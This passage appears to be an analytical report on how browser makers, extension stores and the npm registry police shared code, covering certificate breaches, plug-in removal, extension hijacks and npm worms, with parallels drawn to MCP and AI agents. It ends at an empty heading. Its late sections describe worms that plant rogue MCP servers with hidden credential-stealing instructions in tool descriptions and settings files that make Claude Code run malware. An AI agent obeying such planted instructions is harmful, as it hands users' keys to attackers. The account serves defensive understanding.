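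Operators could not tell whether anyone had taken their keys, and Durumeric and colleagues suspect that this made the extra work seem less urgent. They found no attacks from before the announcement in traffic recorded at four sites, but almost 700 sources tried to exploit the flaw afterwards, the first in under a day. Revocation was also expensive. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, estimated that revoking its customers' certificates would add about $400,000 a month to its traffic costs, because browsers would have to download a much longer list of revoked certificates.

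### One breached authority

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, dates the break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the network with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. A routine check exposed the problem on 19 July. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion.

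It had missed a certificate for google.com and its subdomains. In August an attacker used this certificate to pose as Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the directory that translates site names into internet addresses. The victims' browsers showed a secure connection while the attacker could read their email and collect their passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share one address and some old browsers left no trace in the records.

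The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome had blocked the site. An extra rule in Chrome limited which authorities could vouch for Google's own sites. Browsers without that rule accepted the false certificate, and most sites had no such protection in any browser.

Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. The intruder could also have issued certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Blocking the known false certificates was therefore not enough, so the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar entirely.

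They did this within about a week of the forum post. By 2 September the requests from Iran had almost stopped, according to Virus Bulletin's *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (2011). The removal also affected customers who had done nothing wrong, including some Dutch local councillors who could not log into their webmail. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

### Distrust in stages

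Symantec was harder to remove because far more sites depended on its certificates, which it sold under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla discussion group drew attention to a series of questionable certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations.

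Google distrusted the old certificates in steps so that sites had time to replace them. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records that Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, rejected those from before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest. Chrome 70 followed in October and rejected almost all the rest. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert. The process took 21 months from the first post, and for most of that time Chrome's users still depended on an authority that Google had said it no longer trusted.

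Google used a gentler method with Entrust. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject certificates Entrust issued after 11 November 2024 but accept earlier ones until they expired, so existing customers could change authority at their next renewal. The Chrome team accused Entrust of six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, but not of a breach like DigiNotar's. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misreading of the industry's rules and described the further errors that followed as unrelated to security. In 2025 Google also removed default trust from two other authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in another notice titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*.

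### How a public log exposes a false certificate

A dishonest authority could get around a cut-off date by backdating its certificates, so Chrome relies instead on when a certificate entered a public log, part of a system called Certificate Transparency.

Before an authority issues a certificate, it normally submits a version to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate shortly, and the authority attaches these timestamps to the certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject a public certificate that lacks them. A forger therefore has to log a certificate for these browsers to accept it, and the real site's owner can then find it in the logs.

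To keep its operator from deleting an embarrassing entry later, the log computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes. It combines the hashes in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the whole log. Anyone who saved an earlier top hash can ask for proof that the current log still contains everything the earlier one did. The proofs are short. In a log of a billion certificates, about 30 hashes are enough to show that a particular one is there, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

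With such logs, Google could have found DigiNotar's false certificate within about a day of its issue, instead of 49 days later, when the Gmail user posted. The logs helped in autumn 2026, after attackers hijacked parts of the domain name system for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and obtained certificates for sites that were not theirs. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that 32 of these certificates turned up in the logs. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), Chrome blocked the certificates it knew about, then searched the logs for other victims and blocked the unauthorized certificates it found.

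### Eight keys that anyone could guess

In October 2026 a researcher who goes by the name Wayne showed that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had made a basic error with the keys of eight intermediate certificates. For keys of this type, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve. If *d* is a random 384-bit number, it has about 10¹¹⁵ possible values, so working it out from the public key is impractical. All eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one was 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered every one on a laptop by trying 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on.

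Six of the eight certificates could vouch for websites, and the other two for software. Anyone who tried could have used the six to impersonate any site to a program that trusted them and made no further checks. Wayne reported the problem on 17 October. Chrome blocked the certificates that evening, and Firefox a few hours later. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. No website certificate from these intermediates had appeared in the logs, so browsers that require logging could not have accepted a forged one.

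Most other software had much less protection. Helme lists curl, Python, Node, Go, Java and git among the tools that, by default, trust a list of authorities stored on the machine and check neither the logs nor whether a certificate has been revoked. These programs stay exposed until somebody updates the list. The most popular MCP SDKs are for Python and TypeScript, which usually runs on Node. An agent that connects to a remote tool server may therefore trust the same authorities as a browser but lack the checks that protected browser users in October.

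The response again affected sites that were not at fault. Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root above the faulty intermediates. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public record of the case, links to reports that two Indian government websites no longer loaded.

### Certificates that expire sooner

Revocation worked poorly after Heartbleed, and it doesn't protect programs that never check for it. Nearly all of those programs do check the expiry date, so a shorter lifetime limits the damage even when nobody notices that a key was stolen. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted for Apple's proposal to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (CA/Browser Forum, 2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining, with all four browser makers in favour. The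 rule took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025).

*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the three steps of the cut. The maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Some 398-day certificates issued before the first cut will remain valid until April 2027. By 2029 certificate authorities will also have to repeat their test that a customer controls a site's name if the last one is more than 10 days old, whereas at present they can reuse the result for much longer.

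A 47-day certificate needs replacing about eight times a year, which is hard to do by hand. Google's policy requires certificate authorities to support automatic renewal from 15 March 2027. If most sites automate, replacing certificates, the step neglected after Heartbleed, will become routine, although the software must also create a new key each time.

The new limit would have done little against DigiNotar's intruder. The false Google certificate was issued on 10 July 2011 and would have expired under the limit on 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it. The limit also doesn't apply to intermediate certificates such as eMudhra's, which last for years.

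### Why the browser makers could enforce their rules

A browser maker can distrust a certificate authority without any website's cooperation. The browser checks the certificate on every new secure connection, so a change to its list of trusted authorities protects every user who receives the update. After Heartbleed, by contrast, each website operator had to take several steps, and most took only the first.

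The sanction is also severe. An authority's main product is a certificate that browsers accept, and few sites can tolerate a full-page warning in Chrome, the most widely used browser. A single browser maker can therefore end an authority's business in public website certificates. Staged distrust makes the threat more believable, because Google can now distrust a large authority without breaking thousands of sites on the same day.

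Much of the evidence is public, including the logs, the certificates and the incident reports that authorities must file. This lets outsiders find problems, as they did with Symantec, and makes it harder for a browser maker to act without giving reasons. But problems can go unnoticed until somebody checks the evidence. The eMudhra certificates had been open to inspection for about a year and a half before Wayne tested them, and four root programmes had trusted them throughout.

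Browser makers also used their control of the browser to remove plug-ins, a different kind of shared code. In MCP, the makers of popular hosts are closer to the browser makers' position than the standard's governing body is, because the host decides which servers to connect to. A host maker could refuse a server on every connection, but it would need evidence as good as the logs.

### Whether a few companies should hold this power

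The four browser makers with votes in the Forum are all American, and Google's policy reserves some decisions to its "sole discretion". The browser makers can also overrule the certificate authorities. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut certificate lifetimes to about 13 months, but Apple imposed the cut in its own browser the following year, and Google and Mozilla followed. This makes the near-unanimous vote for a 47-day limit look less like free agreement.

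Some of the rules concern how an authority organises its business. Since June 2026 Google has required authorities to keep website certificates separate from other kinds, such as those for legal signatures. In July it told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority, that six of its intermediate certificates broke this rule, and that Chrome would reject new website certificates under its old root after 30 September. Firmaprofesional then found a seventh in its own review. None of the seven had issued a website certificate. In the incident report *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the authority accepted the decision and admitted that it had twice confirmed it would comply and had ignored several requests for comment. The warning was fair, but Firmaprofesional now issues its public website certificates through DigiCert, which took over Symantec's business. If more small authorities do the same, fewer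 companies will issue website certificates, and distrusting any one of them will be harder.

The European Union tried to give governments a larger part in these decisions. Its revised eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, adopted in 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates from authorities that member states approve. These certificates link a site to a verified legal identity. Supporters argued that publicly accountable regulators, not foreign companies, should decide whom Europeans can trust online, and that users would benefit from seeing who runs a site.

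In November 2023 several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against the draft. They warned that a government could order an authority it had approved to issue false certificates and then read citizens' traffic, and that browsers might have no right to remove that authority. The draft also barred further mandatory requirements for certificates from approved authorities, and critics feared this would stop browsers from requiring those certificates to be publicly logged.

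The DigiNotar case supports the critics on speed. A Dutch regulator had registered the company as an issuer of qualified signatures and ended that registration on 14 September 2011, 11 days after most browser makers had withdrawn their trust. But the Dutch government publicly renounced DigiNotar on 3 September, so governments can act quickly when their own citizens are at risk. The researchers were worried about a government that wanted the false certificates to work, and a regulator answerable to that government would not be a reliable check on it.

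The final regulation is a compromise. Its preamble leaves browsers free to choose how to secure connections, and its articles let them act against a qualified certificate if they have substantiated security concerns. They must notify the Commission and the national supervisor, and the supervisor can ask them to stop if its own investigation finds no reason to withdraw the certificate's status. Browsers can also use their own lists to secure the connection and a second, qualified certificate only to display the site owner's identity. A government's approval of a certificate authority would then affect the name a user sees without letting that authority intercept traffic.

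## Browser plug-ins and extension stores

Browser makers decide which certificates their browsers accept and what outside code may do inside the browser. In the 1990s Netscape let other companies add features to its browser through the Netscape Plug-in API (NPAPI), which other browsers later adopted. Plug-ins brought video, sound and games to the web years before browsers could handle these themselves. They were also a security problem from the start, and browser makers did not finish removing them until 2021.

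### Code with all the user's powers

A plug-in was an ordinary program that the browser started when a page needed it, and it could do anything on the computer that the user could do. Netscape warned users, in a notice reproduced in O'Reilly's *Netscape Plug-Ins*, that plug-ins had full access to all the data on their machines. In 2009 Google's *NPAPI Plugins*, a guide for developers, called the interface "a really big hammer" and explained that Chrome did not sandbox plug-ins (confine them to a restricted area). If a plug-in had a flaw, a malicious web page could use it to install software on the visitor's machine.

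Most people had Adobe Flash, a plug-in that played animations, videos and games. More than 80% of Chrome's daily desktop users visited a site with Flash in 2014, according to the Chromium Blog's *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (2017). Chrome's built-in copy of Flash did not use NPAPI, but a flaw in Flash itself could affect people on any browser or operating system. Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* describes one that worked on Windows, Mac and Linux. A company that had followed Geer and colleagues' advice and bought several operating systems could still have had all of them compromised through that flaw.

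Criminals exploited such flaws with attack kits rented from specialist suppliers. When a victim loaded a hacked page or a malicious advertisement, the kit identified the browser and its plug-ins and chose the attack most likely to work. Seven kits exploited the flaw that worked on all three operating systems. In July 2015, kits also began exploiting two Flash flaws as soon as they became public in a leak from Hacking Team, a company that sold spying software.

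Flash accounted for eight of the ten flaws most associated with attack kits in the first nine months of 2015, according to Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash*. The threat intelligence company ranked the flaws by how often web sources linked them to a kit, not by number of victims. In a separate count by the security company Solutionary (2016), Flash held all ten places for 2015, up from one in 2013, when Java, another plug-in, held eight.

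By 2017 Flash had fallen to three of the top ten places in Recorded Future's ranking, and Microsoft products held the other seven. Recorded Future attributed this mainly to Flash's declining use. Attackers had moved from Java to Flash and then to Microsoft products as the rewards of attacking each one changed, so these rankings don't show whether the total number of attacks fell.

### How browser makers removed plug-ins

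Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would drop the NPAPI plug-in interface. Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) expected this to happen by the end of 2014, but it took until September 2015. Chrome first blocked plug-ins unless the user allowed them, temporarily exempting the most popular. In mid-2014 it made the block harder to click through, which The Chromium Projects' *NPAPI deprecation* describes as a way to discourage developers from using the interface. The exemptions ended in January 2015. In April Chrome turned NPAPI off by default, but companies could turn it back on until the removal in September.

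The delay gave people time to stop using plug-ins, though use of some fell much faster than others. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Schuh, 2014) reports that the share of Chrome users who launched Java in a month fell from 8.9% in September 2013 to 3.7% in October 2014. Over the same period, Google Earth's share fell from 9.1% to 0.1%. The share for Silverlight, Microsoft's competitor to Flash, fell only from 15% to 11%.

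Java applets, small programs that run inside a web page, stopped working in Chrome. Carleton University told its staff that Banner, its administrative system, would no longer work there and that they would have to use a different browser. Firefox could still run applets until March 2017, when Mozilla dropped support for every NPAPI plug-in except Flash. Mozilla's developers planned a long-support release that would keep plug-ins for companies that relied on Java.

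Flash lasted longer, but in July 2017 Adobe announced in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that it would stop updating and distributing the player at the end of 2020, a plan it had made with Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Facebook. By then only 17% of Chrome's daily desktop users visited sites with Flash, because browsers could do most of the same things without it. Adobe ended support on 31 December 2020 and blocked Flash content from running in the player from 12 January 2021 (Adobe, 2021). NDTV reported that Adobe had already put the block into earlier versions, so users could not avoid it by skipping the last update.

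The South African Revenue Service (SARS) had more than three years' notice that support for Flash would end. It converted its busiest tax forms and left the rest for 2021, mistakenly assuming that Flash would go on working after support ended. When the remaining forms failed, SARS (2021) apologised "unreservedly" to taxpayers. Less than two weeks after the shut-off, it released its own web browser with Flash support, according to *No Flash?* (McLeod, 2021). Taxpayers could once again file their returns, but with a plug-in that Adobe no longer repaired.

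### Permissions, store review and remote disabling

Extensions took over part of the plug-ins' role. They are small programs that add features to a browser, such as a password manager or an ad blocker. Early Firefox extensions also ran with all the user's privileges. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) examined 25 popular ones and found that 88% did not need them all. They proposed a system that gives each extension only the privileges it needs, and Chrome adopted it. Each extension declares its permissions in a file called a manifest. Chrome also separates the part of the extension that touches web pages from the part that holds its privileges, so an attacker who takes over the first part does not automatically gain those privileges.

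This design limits what an attacker can gain from a mistake, but developers still make mistakes. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini et al., 2012) reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Permissions can also be very broad. An extension with permission to read and change every website can copy passwords from a bank's login page, and Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* explains that access to passwords or emails is usually not a bug if the extension has the right permission. MCP servers on a user's own machine often lack even these limits. They run with the user's full permissions, as plug-ins did, unless the host or the operating system confines them.

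Most people get extensions from Google's Chrome Web Store, which reviews each submission using automated checks and human reviewers. Reviewers look harder at new developers, dangerous permissions and large changes to the code. They also recheck published extensions from time to time. If an extension violates the store's policies, the severity of the violation determines what happens to copies already installed, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*.

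| Violation | In the store | On users' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The developer usually has 7 to 30 days to fix it | Nothing changes during the warning period |
| More serious | Google removes the extension at once | Chrome disables it if the problem remains for several weeks, but users can turn it back on |
| Malware or another extreme violation | Google removes the extension at once, without notifying the developer | Chrome disables it everywhere, and users cannot turn it back on |

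Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) reported that less than 1% of installs from the Chrome Web Store that year included malware. The figure covers only the malware Google found. The total number of installs is also very large, and 1% of every 100 million would be a million.

Chrome also updates extensions automatically, so a developer's fix can reach nearly all of an extension's users within days, whereas Heartbleed had to be fixed slowly, site by site. Anyone else who can publish under the developer's name can send those users a harmful update just as quickly.

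### The Cyberhaven attack

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, including a Chrome extension with about 400,000 users. On 24 December 2024 one of its employees received an email that looked like a warning from Google about the extension. A link in the email led to a genuine Google page for granting an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to the employee's account. The employee granted access, which let the application publish to the Chrome Web Store in Cyberhaven's name.

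The attacker did not need the employee's password because the employee was already logged in and granted a permission with a click through OAuth, the standard behind the page. The account had Google's Advanced Protection and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Cyberhaven (2024) reports that no prompt for a second proof appeared.

The attacker took a clean copy of the extension, added malicious code and submitted it as version 24.10.4. It passed the store's review and went live at 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December, and browsers began to install it automatically. The code fetched a list of target sites from the attacker's server. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. The code collected login cookies and details of advertising accounts, and it looked for QR codes on the page, probably to get past Facebook's login checks.

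Cyberhaven's security team noticed the malicious package after about 22 hours and removed it within an hour, but its code remained active for just over 25 hours in all, until 2:50 a.m. on 26 December, according to *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024). The company then sent out a clean version through the same automatic updates. Only browsers that had updated during those hours received the malicious code, so the 400,000 users are an upper limit on the number of victims.

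The campaign that compromised Cyberhaven's extension may also have compromised more than 30 others, with over 2.6 million users in total, according to a Booz Allen Hamilton investigation cited in Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025). The campaign had begun by 5 December, and some of the attackers' web addresses dated from March 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions hack may have started much earlier than expected*. The extensions came from unrelated companies and need not have shared any code, but they used the same store, update system and way of granting access to publishers' accounts, which was enough for one phishing method to work on many of them. Worms in the npm package registry later exploited publishers' accounts in a similar way.

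Cyberhaven complained that the store gave publishers few security controls and did not let the company sign its own extension. If the extension had required a signature from a key that only Cyberhaven held, a browser or another program could have rejected the attacker's version even though Google had approved it. Cyberhaven also planned to let customers choose how quickly they received updates. A gradual rollout would have exposed fewer people in the first 22 hours, but it would also delay urgent fixes unless the company could exempt them.

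A year later, in December 2025, researchers found extensions that secretly collected people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. This scheme required no stolen access. More than 900,000 people had downloaded the extensions as productivity tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). The more popular of the two main extensions had 600,000 downloads and Google's "Featured" badge. Google tells users to look at such badges when deciding whether an extension is safe, so its review probably helped the thieves. Marketplaces for agent skills now face the same problem.

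### Manifest V3 and the ad blockers

Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for extensions, in 2018. By the summer of 2025, Chrome had stopped running extensions written for the previous version. Two of the changes matter most here, and only one was very controversial.

The less controversial change bans remotely hosted code. Under the old rules, an extension could pass review with a harmless package and later download and run other code. Now all the code must be in the package that Google reviews. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* also forbids extensions from getting around the ban by including an interpreter that runs complex commands fetched as data. The ban is a good rule, but it would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attacker, who put the malicious code in the package and fetched only the list of targets.

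The same rule would be hard to apply to agents. A remote MCP server is remotely hosted code by design, and its operator can change it after a registry has approved it. The language model is also close to the kind of interpreter the rule forbids, because it reads outside text and acts on it.

The dispute was mostly about how extensions block network requests. When a page loads an image, a script or an advertisement, the browser sends a request for it. Under the old rules, Chrome could pass each request to an extension and wait for the extension's code to allow or block it. Under Manifest V3, most extensions have to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking.

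Google argued that this is safer and faster. An ad blocker no longer needs access to every address a person visits, so a malicious or hijacked one can steal less, and pages don't have to wait for its code to run. Apple, which depends much less on advertising, had already introduced a similar system in Safari.

Developers of ad blockers objected that Chrome limits the number of rules and that a fixed list cannot do everything their own code could. Raymond Hill, who created the popular ad blocker uBlock Origin, released uBlock Origin Lite, a less capable version for the new system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the security benefit was small because an extension with the right permissions could no longer block requests but could still watch them, which is enough for spying. The extensions that collected AI conversations support this point, because researchers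 found them months after Chrome had stopped running the old kind of extension. They don't show how many other attacks the new rules prevented.

The damage to ad blocking may also be smaller than critics feared. Google raised the limits on rules after complaints. When Lukic and Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared ad blockers of both kinds in 2025, they found no significant loss of effectiveness. Because such a test measures performance at one time, it can't show how well ad blockers will keep up if advertisers change their methods to exploit the new limits.

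Google had a security reason to restrict extensions, but it also had a commercial reason to weaken ad blockers, because it earns most of its revenue from advertising. The same rule served both purposes, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each counted. Through Chrome, Google can disable an extension on every machine, whether the extension is malware or a non-malicious ad blocker like uBlock Origin, which had tens of millions of users. Even when a control point is built for good security reasons, its owner can later use it for other purposes.

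Google made an exception for companies, which can still install extensions that use the old blocking method on computers they manage. Individual Chrome users did not get that choice, but they could switch to Firefox, where Mozilla kept the old method available. The option to switch limits Google's power as long as another browser maker is willing to decide differently.

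## The npm package registry and its worms

npm is the main registry of JavaScript code, run by GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft. Developers use npm to build websites, servers and programming tools, and MCP's TypeScript SDK is an npm package too. Unlike a hijacked Chrome extension, a hijacked npm package also endangers people who have never heard of it, because most packages need other packages and npm installs them all together.

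### One maintainer and thousands of projects

An npm package is a piece of code with a name and a version number. Its author lists the packages it depends on, and those have dependencies too, so one `npm install` command can fetch a long chain of code written by strangers. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, 2026) found that 61% of 1.08 million packages depend on at least one other, and that 22% have a publicly known flaw somewhere in the chain.

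Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, measured these chains in April 2018. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies, but through them it relied on about 80 other packages. About 40 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions, could change the code its users received. By then, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015, and 20 maintainers together could affect more than half the registry.

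A new version can reach all these users without anyone choosing it. By default, npm records a range of acceptable versions, and a fresh install takes the newest version in that range. The range `^8.3.5`, for example, allows anything from 8.3.5 up to but not including 9.0.0. A package can also contain install scripts, which are commands that npm has traditionally run during installation with the user's full permissions. Only 2.2% of packages have them, according to an earlier study cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), but anyone who can publish a new version can add one.

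*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) used a newer and larger map of 1.57 million packages and weighted the results by downloads. In its simulation, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages affected 1.93% of all npm downloads on average, or about 230 million downloads a day at the 2024 rate of about 12 billion. This shows that the concentration persists, although the figure is not directly comparable with the 2018 ones, which count packages.

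Developers can protect a project with a lock file, which keeps every package in the dependency chain at an exact version until somebody updates the file. About 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample had one. Security guides often recommend the simpler step of fixing only the versions of direct dependencies, but this leaves most of the chain free to change. It can also force npm to install several versions of the same package. He and colleagues estimate that it increases exposure to malicious updates in projects with about 500 or more dependencies. Coordinated action works better. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages fixed the versions of their own dependencies, the average attack would spread about 30% less far.

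### Eleven lines of code

In March 2016 the developer Azer Koçulu had 273 packages on npm, including one called kik. The messaging company Kik wanted the name, and npm, the company that then ran the registry, decided in Kik's favour. On 22 March Koçulu removed all 273 packages, including left-pad, an 11-line function that adds characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. The removal broke widely used programming tools, including Babel, Atom, Ember and React Native, according to InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016).

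npm later reported that hundreds of installs a minute had begun to fail. Another developer published an identical left-pad within ten minutes as version 1.0.0, but this did not fix several popular tools, because they relied on a package that required exactly version 0.0.3. Requiring an exact version helps protect against malicious updates, but here it prolonged the outage. The registry did not allow anyone to republish a removed version, so npm made an exception and restored 0.0.3 from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

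The following week npm changed its rules. Authors could still remove a version in its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other people's installs. If an author removed a whole package, npm would put a placeholder under its name so that a stranger could not take the name and send code to the package's former users. The company could repair the damage because it held a copy of everything, and it could prevent a repeat by changing one policy. It had known that packages were becoming more interconnected, but it acted only after an author had broken thousands of projects.

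### How Shai-Hulud spread

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. When a developer or an automated build machine installed an infected package, an install script searched the machine for tokens, strings of characters that let a program log in without a password. The worm posted the stolen tokens in a public GitHub repository, also named Shai-Hulud. If one of them was an npm token, the worm used it to publish infected versions of the victim's packages, which spread the worm to other machines that installed them. The worm used publishing rights that the registry had granted to the victim, so it did not need a flaw in npm's software.

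News of the worm was out by 17 September. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reports that GitHub said on 22 September it had removed more than 500 packages. GitHub also blocked new uploads that matched the worm. Dan Lorenc, who heads the security company Chainguard, told Decipher that people took this attack more seriously than the usual ones because it stole the keys to companies' infrastructure rather than cryptocurrency. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, urged developers to adopt logins that resist phishing.

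A second version in November infected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to figures from the security company Datadog cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It again put stolen data in public GitHub repositories and needed no central server, so defenders had no single machine to shut down. It was built to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out the stolen data, though how often it did so is unclear.

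### Worms in the settings of AI agents

Early in 2026, a similar worm planted a rogue MCP server in the settings of the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf, according to ClawSafety (2026). These tools loaded the rogue server alongside the user's legitimate ones, and the server's tool descriptions contained hidden instructions for stealing login keys. The worm waited 48 hours before spreading further, which made it harder for victims to connect the infection with the package they had installed.

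The attacks also became faster. On 11 May, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. PulseAugur's *NPM Worm Infects 639 Packages, Targets Developer Tools* reports that a wave on 19 May infected 639 packages in under 40 minutes and left commands in Claude Code and VS Code that would run the worm again.

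The ChainDrop worm struck on 4 August. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, traces it to the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 154 million weekly downloads. The attacker used this account to put the worm into keyv and ten related packages. The worm then spread by itself to 433 more, including packages from Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik. The security company Aikido found more infected packages, at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

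The attacker also added settings files to keyv's source code on GitHub. One made Claude Code run the worm at the start of any session in the code's folder, and another made VS Code run it when someone opened the folder. A developer who downloaded the source code and started Claude Code there could infect their machine without installing any package. The worm was built to add the same files to its victims' repositories. Removing packages from npm does not stop the worm from spreading this way.

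*Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 8 October a worm in the Tensorlake package again targeted Claude's settings, along with cloud passwords. It left a program on the victim's machine that monitored the stolen GitHub token and deleted the user's home folder if anyone revoked the token. ChainDrop had set a similar trap. Victims had to find and remove the program before revoking the token, and the thief could keep using the token in the meantime. In June GitHub had released a tool for instantly revoking all of a user's credentials at a company, but in these attacks, using it before removing the program could trigger the trap.

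### What the registry changed

After the first worm, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) announced stricter logins, tokens with narrower permissions, and wider use of trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, a project registers the automated process that builds its releases, and this process proves its identity to npm each time it publishes. The project then has no long-lived npm token for a worm to steal. The release can also carry provenance, a signed record of the source code and process that produced it. Registries for Python, Ruby, Rust and .NET packages already offered trusted publishing. According to heise's *After major npm attack*, GitHub had meant to let trusted publishing spread on npm at its own pace, but the attacks forced GitHub to move faster.

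More changes followed in 2026, most of them listed in GitHub's July review.

| Measure | Date | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter logins, narrower tokens, more trusted publishing | Announced September 2025 | Publishing with a stolen token or a phished login code | An attacker who controls the project's build process |
| Staged publishing, in which a person approves each release with a second proof of identity | May 2026 | Automatic publishing by a worm | Any project that has not turned it on |
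| 72-hour freeze on high-impact accounts after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | June 2026 | Taking over a popular maintainer's account | An attacker who changes neither |
| Install scripts off by default in npm version 12 | Announced June 2026 | Running code during installation | Older versions of npm, and code that runs later |
| Three-day wait before Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, proposes a new version | July 2026 | Spreading in the first hours after release | Updates made by other means |

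Nearly all of these protections came after the damage. The account freeze, for instance, came about three months after an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular library for fetching data from the web, and changed the account's email address. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) promised staged publishing and acknowledged that maintainers had asked for it for years.

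Attackers soon found ways around the new rules. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) describes a July attack on AsyncAPI's packages that ran its code when a program loaded the package, so turning off install scripts would not have stopped it. ChainDrop's first packages came through trusted publishing with valid provenance because the attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used the project's own build process to publish them. The provenance correctly identified the code but could not show that the maintainer had approved it. Staged publishing is optional, but it would probably have stopped these releases because approving them takes more than a GitHub login. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that another attack at the end of August produced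 ten malicious versions with valid provenance.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether users could do better by checking this evidence themselves. One alternative program for installing npm packages, pnpm, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. The rule would have caught the axios attack, but only 12% at most of the 4,229 malicious versions in a census going back to April 2023. It also blocked legitimate releases. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular packages with the rule on, 14 of the 16 failures came from one security fix for the package semver, which a maintainer had published by hand, without provenance.

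The registry also scans every upload. GitHub says that people publish more than 30,000 packages a day, that hundreds contain malicious code, and that a human confirms each detection before the company acts. Without that step, a false alarm rate of 1% would block about 300 legitimate packages a day. The scan can miss known attacks. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Aikido found four releases that had passed the scan with a copy of the worm that researchers had already documented.

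### How fast the worms and the registry moved

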